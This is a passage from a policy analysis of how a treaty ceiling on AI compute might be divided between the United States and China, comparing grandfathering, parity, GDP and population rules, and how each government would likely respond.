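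Moving the baseline date changes grandfathered shares only if the two countries' stocks grow at different rates. If both stocks triple, the ratio between them stays the same. If the American stock triples in a year while the Chinese stock doubles, a ratio of 5 to 1 becomes 7.5 to 1, and setting the baseline date one year later reduces China's share from 17 units in 100 to 12.

Fast growth makes each country's share depend heavily on recent chip purchases. If the world stock grows to 2.6 times its size in a year, 62 per cent of it is new by the end. If China starts with 15 per cent and receives 5 per cent of the new compute, its share falls to 0.38 × 15 + 0.62 × 5, or about 9 per cent. If it starts with 5 per cent and receives 15 per cent of the new compute, its share rises to about 11 per cent. One year of looser or tighter American export rules could therefore greatly change a share that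 China might then keep for decades.

The choice of year matters less to the United States. 何 reports that the country acquired 78 per cent of new compute in the first half of 2026. If it acquired the same share of a full year's additions, its share of the world stock would rise from 75 to 77 per cent.

All this assumes that governments set the ceiling separately and use the baseline only to divide it. They could instead set each country's limit as a percentage of its own baseline, as under the Kyoto Protocol. If the American stock grew 2.6 times during 2025, to 15 million H100-equivalents, a limit of 100 per cent of holdings at the end of 2024 would allow the United States 5.8 million, less than 40 per cent of what it held a year later.

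### How the choice of what to count changes them

China's share also depends on whether the treaty counts chips or computing power. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 per cent of their computing power, partly because it relies more on weaker chips. Grandfathering the number of chips would therefore give China nearly twice the share it would get from grandfathering computing power.

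Even computing power is only a rough measure of what chips can do. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, raw compute grew 2.6 times over the year, while capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and on the connections between chips, grew 4.6 times. The average H100-equivalent could therefore do about 77 per cent more of this work than a year earlier. Correcting for this difference might favour either country. The United States has more of the newest chips, but Nvidia reduced the calculating speed of some chips it designed for China and kept their fast memory.

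Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median to the low estimate of China's compute raises its share of the world total from 5 to about 8 per cent, and adding the top of the range raises it to 13. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's 15 million H100-equivalents needed a little over 10 gigawatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would run very roughly 2.2 million. That is more than Epoch AI's upper figure, but the *No Red Flags* figure covers most of another year.

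Under grandfathering, a country gets credit only for chips it declares, so Chinese companies would have to admit to owning smuggled hardware to keep the right to replace it. Equal per-capita shares would instead give countries a reason to hide chips, because the allowance is the same whatever a country owns and any hidden chips would be on top of it.

China's starting share would also depend on how a treaty counted the chips it rents abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that China has access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents, about a million of them through foreign cloud services. Both figures are for 2026, so they are not comparable with the stock at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares an estimate of 2.7 million, based on chip supplies and cloud access,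 with one of 2.8 million, based on the work that Chinese AI companies do. If a treaty assigned rented chips to the user, China would start with a larger share, but Chinese companies could no longer get around their limit by renting abroad.

### Building before the baseline date

If governments expected grandfathering, the size of each one's incentive to stockpile chips before the baseline date would follow from the formula. With a ceiling C, a country's holdings x and a world stock T, its allowance is

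a = C × x / T

One more chip raises both x and T. If the ceiling equals the stock, the allowance rises by about 1 − x/T, or one minus the country's present share. A country with a small share therefore gains nearly a whole chip of allowance for each chip it buys, while a country with a large share gains much less, because each new chip lowers the allowance it gets for the chips it already has.

With the ceiling at 20 million H100-equivalents, China would gain more allowance than the United States by buying another million while every other country's stock stayed the same. On the low estimate, China's stock would rise from 1 million to 2 million and its allowance would become 20 × 2/21, or 1.9 million, a gain of 0.9 million. On the high estimate, it would gain 0.8 million. The United States' stock would rise from 15 million to 16 million and its allowance would become 20 × 16/21, or 15.2 million,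 a gain of 0.2 million.

The difference is even greater in a treaty between just the United States and China. On the low estimate, China could double its share of the initial holdings by buying 1 million H100-equivalents. The United States would then have to buy 15 million to restore the old ratio, so it would be cheaper to stop the sale to China.

Under grandfathering, a chip bought before the baseline date is worth much more than the computing it does, because it comes with an allowance. The chip wears out after about five years, but the allowance might last for twenty, long enough to replace the chip three times. Companies might therefore buy chips they have no current use for. A treaty could exclude chips that haven't been installed, but owners could get around that fairly easily by installing them.

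If every country responds in the same way, none gains. If they all double their holdings before the date, the shares stay at 75 per cent for the United States and 5 or 15 per cent for China, but the world has 40 million H100-equivalents when the ceiling is 20 million, so owners must switch off half. Until they do, the world has twice the computing power that the ceiling was meant to allow, at what might be a delicate stage of the negotiations.

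Setting the baseline at a date before talks begin would stop countries from raising their shares by buying chips during the talks, but the stock grows so fast that the baseline would soon be out of date. After two years of talks, 85 to 91 per cent of the stock would be newer than the baseline. Countries could agree to stop buying chips during the talks, but that agreement would itself be a temporary compute ceiling with grandfathered shares.

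### Allowances without chips

Equal per-capita shares raise more concern about surplus entitlements than about stockpiling. China would have a surplus because of its large population, unlike Russia, whose surplus under Kyoto came from a shrinking economy.

The size of China's surplus would depend on which countries join. In a worldwide treaty with a ceiling of 20 million, China's allowance is 3.4 million. It holds 1 million on the low estimate and 3 million on the high one, so its surplus is 2.4 million or 0.4 million. In a treaty between the United States and China alone, the population rule gives China four-fifths of the total. That is 12.9 million on the low estimate or 14.5 million on the high one, which leaves a surplus of about 11.9 million or 11.5 million.

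China could not fill a surplus of that size quickly. The Institute for Progress figures imply that China's compute, not counting foreign cloud services, will grow from about 3.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 6 million in 2027. At that pace, China would need about five years to fill the surplus, even if no chips wore out. The forecast assumes that about 65 per cent of China's capacity in 2027 will come from American-designed chips, which American export rules restrict. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory.

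The buyer's government, as well as the seller's, can block chip sales. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. A government that wants its companies to buy domestic chips may prefer to leave part of its allowance unused.

If China neither used its surplus nor sold it, a ceiling meant to hold compute at its present level would reduce it by about two-thirds to three-quarters. Almost all of the reduction would be in American data centres. On the low estimate, the United States would have to come down to 3.1 million H100-equivalents and China would still have 1 million, for a total of 4.1 million under a ceiling of 16 million. On the high estimate, the total would be 6.5 million under a ceiling of 18 million.

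Trading permits would avoid this. On the low estimate, the United States would need to buy about 11.9 million permits, which equals China's surplus because the ceiling is set at what the two countries already have. The chips would stay where they are, and the United States would pay China about $12 billion for every $1,000 in the permit price. If permits expired, it would have to buy them again.

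If a worldwide treaty divided compute by population, India would get 17.8 per cent, or about 3.6 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than China's 17.2 per cent. All countries other than the United States and China together hold between 2 and 4 million, so India's allowance might exceed their combined total. The largest Indian project in Epoch AI's cluster data, a data centre that Reliance Industries plans for 2027, would have an estimated 1.1 million H100-equivalents, less than a third of the allowance. If the treaty used GDP at market rates instead, India would get only 0.7 million, so it has far more reason than China to insist on population.

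### Which results survive every estimate

More accurate chip counts would not change the order of the rules in a two-country treaty. Grandfathering gives the United States the most, followed by GDP at market rates, parity, GDP at purchasing power and population. China's order is the reverse. Grandfathering would stop being the best rule for the United States only if China's holdings exceeded 63 per cent of America's, which is the ratio of their GDPs at market rates (19.4/30.6). The high estimate of China's holdings is 20 per cent of America's, and it would have to be too low by a factor of about three for that to happen. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts US compute at roughly seven times China's, well inside the range of estimates.

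The size of the bilateral surplus is nearly as certain. On either estimate of China's stock, a division by population would entitle China to between 11 and 12 million H100-equivalents more than it has. The surplus changes little between the estimates because a larger Chinese stock also raises the joint ceiling, and therefore China's allowance.

It is uncertain whether China would gain much if a worldwide treaty divided compute by population instead of grandfathering. Its share would more than triple on the low estimate of its current computing power and barely change on the high one. If inspectors counted chips instead of computing power, China would do slightly better under grandfathering, with 18 per cent compared with 17 per cent under a population rule.

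## How the United States and China would read each rule

Neither the United States nor China has publicly proposed a rule for dividing compute between countries. American officials reject international control of AI and want to keep their country's lead, so if they accepted a ceiling on compute, they would probably want shares based on existing holdings. Chinese officials hold that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, which is a reason to oppose shares based on existing holdings but does not settle what should replace them. Anything more specific about how the two governments would react is an inference from these statements and from their conduct in talks on climate, trade and weapons.

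### What they agreed in autumn 2026

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September 2026 to prepare a summit, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). President Xi Jinping then spent three days in Washington, after which both governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two announcements together. They are nearly identical, but the White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese State Council calls it the "AI Dialogue".

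The governments had not explained which incidents would justify using the channel, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, but ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs. China welcomed the dialogue a few days later, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

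Bessent described the dialogue's agenda in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development.

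Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication on safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, but it does not mention a military agreement. Trump told an interviewer that both leaders favoured some minimum guardrails but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

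None of these statements mentions a compute ceiling or national shares. The leaders may have brought up limits in private, but nothing they announced would require either country to give up chips, declare how many it has or admit inspectors.

The two governments moved further apart on chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions, including those on data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) quotes a consultant who thinks that farm trade is much easier to advance than AI or chip controls and that the two sides may want easy results first.

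### American statements on leadership and control

The Trump administration has consistently wanted the United States to win in AI. Vice President J.D. Vance told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, called global technological dominance a national security imperative. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. A year later Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and in November 2026 he said he would not allow strong regulation meant to hold the technology back. Bessent called the lead of American laboratories the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

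Taken at face value, these statements mean that the US government rejects any ceiling on compute, so the question of how to divide it into shares doesn't arise. But the same government sets numerical limits for other countries. The H200 rule ties Chinese purchases to American ones, and the United Arab Emirates has reportedly negotiated an annual number of chips. American officials therefore accept that someone can count chips and enforce a total. They object to limits on American companies and to anyone else administering limits.

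A later administration might be more willing, but a treaty would still need 67 votes in the Senate. Republicans lost control of Congress in the November 2026 elections, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), but that may make little difference. The Senate Democratic leader, Charles Schumer, responded to Trump's meeting with Xi and President Putin by accusing him of bowing to America's adversaries. An allocation that looked generous to China would probably lose votes in both parties, as Kyoto's exemption for China did in 1997.

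### Chinese statements on equal rights and obligations

China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 holds that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have equal rights to develop and use AI. It also opposes technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", which in Chinese diplomatic language includes American export controls. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which Premier Li Qiang presented in July 2025, calls for more data centres and computing power around the world, common technical standards, and help for developing countries in particular, but it has no formula for dividing compute between countries.

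The Initiative's wording gives less support to any one rule than it seems to. It assigns the right to countries, not people, so it is a poor basis for shares by population. An equal right to develop something is also different from a right to an equal amount of it. A Chinese negotiator could use the wording to attack export controls or a permanent American lead, but would need a further argument to justify a particular share.

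China has since created an organisation to carry out part of this programme. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, among them Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed an agreement founding the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Beijing promised developing countries 5,000 training and research places over five years and cooperation centres for several regional groups. That is about 1,000 places a year for the whole developing world, and the promise includes no set quantity of chips. Bilal Habib Qazi, an analyst in Islamabad, argues in Asia Times (2026) that the offer meets a real need, but that Beijing is also building influence over standards in an area where Washington has usually led.

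*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a report for the World Internet Conference, cites the climate principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) as a model for sharing obligations. The World Internet Conference is a Beijing-based organisation that grew out of an annual conference hosted by the Chinese government. Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, of Cambridge, led the work, and the contributors include staff of Alibaba, Tencent and ZTE as well as foreign academics. The report proposes a framework centred on the United Nations and criticises export controls and "technological blockades". It is probably close to official thinking, but it does not commit the Chinese government to anything.

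The report applies CBDR to duties in governing AI, not to chips. Dividing those duties unequally can leave the distribution of compute unchanged. In the earlier example, country A could pay 80 per cent of the cost of inspections and safety research, because it is richer and further ahead, and still keep 80 per cent of the chips.

### Whether the country that is behind gains from limits

Some American analysts distrust any Chinese interest in limits. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, give two reasons why Beijing would want AI arms control. They say Beijing expects to cheat while American courts make American companies comply. They also say it is behind in both the largest models and the hardware to run them, so slowing everyone else down would help it catch up.

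On nuclear weapons, however, China has cited its much smaller arsenal as a reason to reject limits. Trump has wanted a three-way treaty with Russia and China since his first term, and China has consistently refused. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at just over 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia.

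The two observations are compatible once the allocation rule is taken into account. Suppose the United States has 83 units of compute and China has 17, which is the split under the high estimate of China's holdings. If there is no treaty and both triple their stocks, the gap grows from 66 units to 198. A ceiling with grandfathered shares keeps the gap at 66, but it also prevents China from closing it. Equal shares close the gap immediately. A country that is behind therefore gains most from limits that let it catch up, and it gains from a freeze only if it would otherwise have fallen further behind.

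How much Beijing would value a freeze depends on how it rates its own chip industry. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. If Chinese leaders agreed, they might prefer a freeze to an open race, but their low purchases of H200s suggest that they are counting on domestic production.

Dodge and Hochberg also argue that computing time, model weights, talent and electricity are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings". Their argument is more convincing about how people use compute than about the hardware. They point out that one model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without any change an inspector could see. Large clusters of chips are easier to find, and American export rules already depend on counting them.

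### Grandfathering: an American lead made permanent

American officials would probably find grandfathering the easiest rule to accept. In a treaty between the two countries alone, it would give the United States 83 to 94 percent of the total and turn the lead that Bessent wants to protect into a legal entitlement. They would still object that a fixed total stops American companies from growing, and some members of Congress, such as Representative Moolenaar, would object because they want China to have less compute than it has now.

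A likely American counter-offer is a fixed ratio between the two countries' compute, with a rising total, which would let American companies keep building. American officials could present China's growing allowance as a reward for compliance, although the ratio would preserve the American advantage.

China would almost certainly refuse grandfathering, for the reason it gives about warheads. Its official view is that the countries with the largest nuclear arsenals have a special responsibility to cut first. The same argument applied to compute would have the United States make significant cuts before China accepted any limit. China's arsenal is about 11 per cent of the American and Chinese total, which falls between the 6 and 17 per cent of compute that grandfathering would give it. China also has a grievance over compute that it does not have over warheads, because American export controls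 have kept its holdings down.

Growing countries in the ozone treaties accepted grandfathering when the baseline years were far enough ahead. A future baseline would help China less than that precedent suggests, because the United States is still acquiring most of the world's new compute. China would also need the export controls lifted early enough to build up its compute before the baseline date. The United States would see that request as the real purpose of the negotiation.

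The naval ratio of 1922 suggests how the country with the smaller share might see such a division. Japan had asked for 70 per cent of the American battleship tonnage and settled for 60, after the United States and Britain promised not to fortify most of their islands in the western Pacific further. The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted because Japan could not afford a race against a much larger economy, and without the treaty the ratio might well have become worse. Many Japanese officers nevertheless took the 5:5:3 ratio to mean that their country ranked below the other two. When the government accepted a similar ratio for heavy cruisers in 1930, an ultranationalist shot the prime minister, who died of his wounds the next year. In 1934 Japan demanded a common upper limit for all three navies and gave notice that it would leave the treaty. Japan's turn to militarism had many other causes,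 but the episode shows that a government can accept a ratio because it makes material sense and then be unable to defend it at home. The compute ratio would be far more lopsided, between 5:1 and 15:1, and Xi describes the relationship he wants with the United States in terms of "respect, fairness and reciprocity".

### Equal shares for the two powers

Parity would raise China's share from at most 17 units in 100 to 50. It would also recognise China as an equal, which the naval ratio denied Japan, and it fits the language of equal rights fairly well. Chinese negotiators could cite an American precedent. The first strategic arms agreement, in 1972, allowed the Soviet Union 1,618 land-based long-range missiles and the United States 1,054. Congress responded with a resolution, written by Senator Henry Jackson, asking that future treaties not give the United States lower limits than the Soviet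 Union.

American officials would answer that the two superpowers already had roughly comparable forces when they agreed on equal ceilings, whereas parity in compute would require the United States to give up 33 to 44 of every 100 units that it and China hold between them.

They would also worry about cheating, and Dodge and Hochberg's argument is stronger here than it is against limits in general. If each side may have 50 units and China hides another 10, China leads by 60 to 50. If the legal split is 83 to 17, the same 10 hidden units leave the United States ahead by 83 to 27. A lead protects against violations, so a government that expects its rival to cheat will ask for more than half. Reliable inspection would make this argument much weaker, but each country would first have to let the other into its data centres.

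The United States might counter by offering equality in something other than compute. Both countries could face the same limit on the size of a training run or on the capability of their systems, and each could hold an equal vote in the body that runs the treaty, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Washington could call those terms equal while keeping most of the chips. China might accept them for a few years if its companies were still buying and building, but probably not permanently.

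China could demand that data centres in Japan, Britain and the Gulf states count towards the American limit, especially those that American companies own. The Soviet Union repeatedly made a similar demand about British and French missiles during the Cold War, and the United States refused. If the treaty counted chips by owner, most of the chips in these data centres would fall under the American limit anyway, so much of the dispute would be about the accounting rule.

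An agreement between the United States and China would leave out all other countries, which together hold between 10 and 20 per cent of the world's compute. These countries could buy the chips that the two powers had agreed not to buy. At half a million chips a year, the United Arab Emirates alone would soon have a substantial stock. The two powers would have to persuade or force others to accept limits they had not helped to set. That would be especially awkward for China, which presents itself as a spokesman for developing countries and argues for governance through the United Nations. In 2009 its premier, Wen Jiabao, told President Obama that China disagreed with the idea of a "G2" in which the two countries would run the world. Beijing might therefore ask for parity with the United States and a reserve for other countries. It might also want the new organisation in Shanghai to help administer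 the reserve, though Washington would be unlikely to agree to that.

Equal shares for every country would leave the United States and China with almost nothing, and both would refuse. Each side's combined share would then depend on its coalition. The United States and its allies in the top tier of its former export framework would hold 18 of 193 shares, or 9 per cent, excluding Taiwan, which is not a member of the United Nations. The 29 signatories of the Shanghai agreement would hold 15 per cent. American officials would notice the difference, even though signatories such as Indonesia and Kazakhstan are hardly allies of China in the way that Britain and Japan are allies of the United States.

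### Shares by GDP

A rule based on GDP at market rates would give the United States 61 of every 100 units. That is much less than it has now but still a clear lead, so American negotiators might fall back on this rule if they could not get grandfathering. They could argue that a larger economy has more use for computing. China would get 39 units, more than twice its current share even on the high estimate of its holdings, and might well treat that as a starting point for negotiating a larger share.

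China's obvious counter-offer is to allocate compute by GDP at purchasing power, which would raise it to 57. But China would then have to present itself as the world's largest economy, which its officials have avoided doing. When the World Bank published new purchasing-power figures in 2014, China's statistics office expressed reservations about the method and declined to endorse the results for China. Claiming chips based on the larger figure would also make it harder for China to seek leniency as a developing country in the same treaty or in the next round of climate talks.

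The International Monetary Fund (IMF) already uses a compromise between GDP at market rates and GDP at purchasing power. Its formula for members' quotas, which largely determine their contributions and votes, includes a GDP measure that gives a weight of 60 per cent to market rates and 40 per cent to purchasing power. Applied to the two countries' shares of world GDP, this blend gives the United States 0.6 × 26.2 + 0.4 × 14.7 = 21.6 per cent and China 0.6 × 16.6 + 0.4 × 19.7 = 17.8 per cent. A treaty between the two alone that used these shares would give 55 units to the United States and 45 to China.

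But the IMF's members use that formula as a guide and negotiate the actual quotas. In 2023 they agreed, with American support, to raise all quotas by 50 per cent in proportion to the existing ones. This left China with about 6 per cent of the total, although it produces about 17 per cent of world output and had asked for shares that reflected its economic weight. The increase grandfathered the existing shares, so China would have good reason to insist on exact percentages in a compute treaty instead of a formula for later use.

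### Shares by population

In a treaty between only the United States and China, equal per-capita allocation would give China 80% of the compute, so on paper it is the best rule for China and the worst for the United States. No American official has discussed it for compute. The Senate would likely object, since it unanimously opposed a climate treaty that merely exempted developing countries, and this rule would give a military rival four times the American allowance. With permit trading, the United States would pay China for the right to run American chips, which senators might find even harder to accept.

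China has said little to suggest that it would ask for the 80 per cent share that a per-capita split with the United States would give it. Chinese institutes proposed per-capita carbon budgets around 2009, but in climate talks the government mostly used per-capita figures defensively. It would probably cite its population again to reject a small share, rather than to demand 80 per cent, which would end the negotiation.

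Under a worldwide treaty, China would have another reason to be cautious about a population rule. India overtook it in population in 2023, so India would get slightly more compute. The gap would grow, because China's share of world population is falling while India's is expected to stay near 17 per cent until 2050. Because India has very little compute today, the rule would also do far more for India than for China, and the two countries' troops fought a deadly clash on their Himalayan border in 2020. India has made this kind of argument before, when it proposed equal emission rights at Kyoto. At the Paris summit in 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi listed computing power among the things developing countries lack most.

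If population did come up, China would benefit most from a rule that fixed population figures at the year of signature, and India from one that updated them. The United States could exploit this disagreement by offering India chips or data centres outside the formula. Since July 2025 it has had a programme to export complete packages of American chips, models and software to friendly countries, which is the closest current American policy comes to a counter-offer on equity.

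Contraction and convergence would reach the same outcome gradually, and the two governments would argue more about the convergence date than about the principle. The rule would appeal to the United States for its early years, when the country keeps its present share, and to China for its final allocation. Each would doubt that the other would stay in the agreement until then. The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, so Beijing would have reason to want most of the change early. Washington would fear that China would use the grandfathered years to build a domestic chip industry and then leave.

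A schedule that ends at parity instead of population shares might do better, because neither side has to accept a permanently lower position. If the split started at 83 to 17 and changed at a constant rate, it would be about 67 to 33 halfway through. No official on either side has suggested this, and American politicians would still have to agree to give up their country's lead gradually.

### Differentiated responsibilities and China's standing

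CBDR is the principle China knows best, and the World Internet Conference report shows that people close to the government have thought about using it for AI. China would probably read it to mean that the United States, because it is furthest ahead in AI, should accept tighter limits sooner, pay more, and stop withholding technology. China could add that a country under export controls cannot owe the same duties as the country that imposes them.

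American officials would see differentiation as a repeat of the Kyoto Protocol, and could cite the Senate's 2022 declaration that China is not a developing country. They could also point to a 2025 case, cited by Dodge and Hochberg, in which the AI company Anthropic said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's model to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about 30 targets. On this view, China already bears a large responsibility for AI risk, and differentiation should increase its duties.

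In September 2025 Premier Li Qiang announced that China would not seek new special and differential treatment in current or future negotiations at the World Trade Organization (WTO). This treatment lets developing countries claim longer deadlines and weaker obligations. Officials stressed that China remained a developing country and would keep the treatment it already had. An American negotiator could cite the decision as an admission that China no longer needs easier terms. China would reply that the decision was a voluntary concession on trade with no bearing on other treaties. Both positions are defensible, but the decision makes it harder for China to treat leniency in a new agreement as an automatic right.

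China's duties would also depend on how a treaty measured capability. At market rates, China's GDP per head is about $13,700, slightly below the world average of $14,200 and less than a sixth of the American figure of $88,000. By that measure, it can fairly ask for easier terms than the United States. But capability in AI depends on companies, engineers and data centres, and in those China is second only to the United States. If a treaty measured capability that way, China would be among the countries with the heaviest duties, alongside the United States.

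For this reason China may prefer that CBDR impose only general duties, so that it can promise help without accepting a classification. It can offer training places and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, at little cost. Dodge and Hochberg describe how quickly large American and Chinese companies adopted the open-weight model that the Chinese firm DeepSeek released in January 2025. The United States could offer access to its companies' services and sales of its chips to friendly governments. Each offer would tie the recipients to the country that makes it, and developing countries that wanted a guaranteed amount of compute would have to press both governments to commit to a figure.
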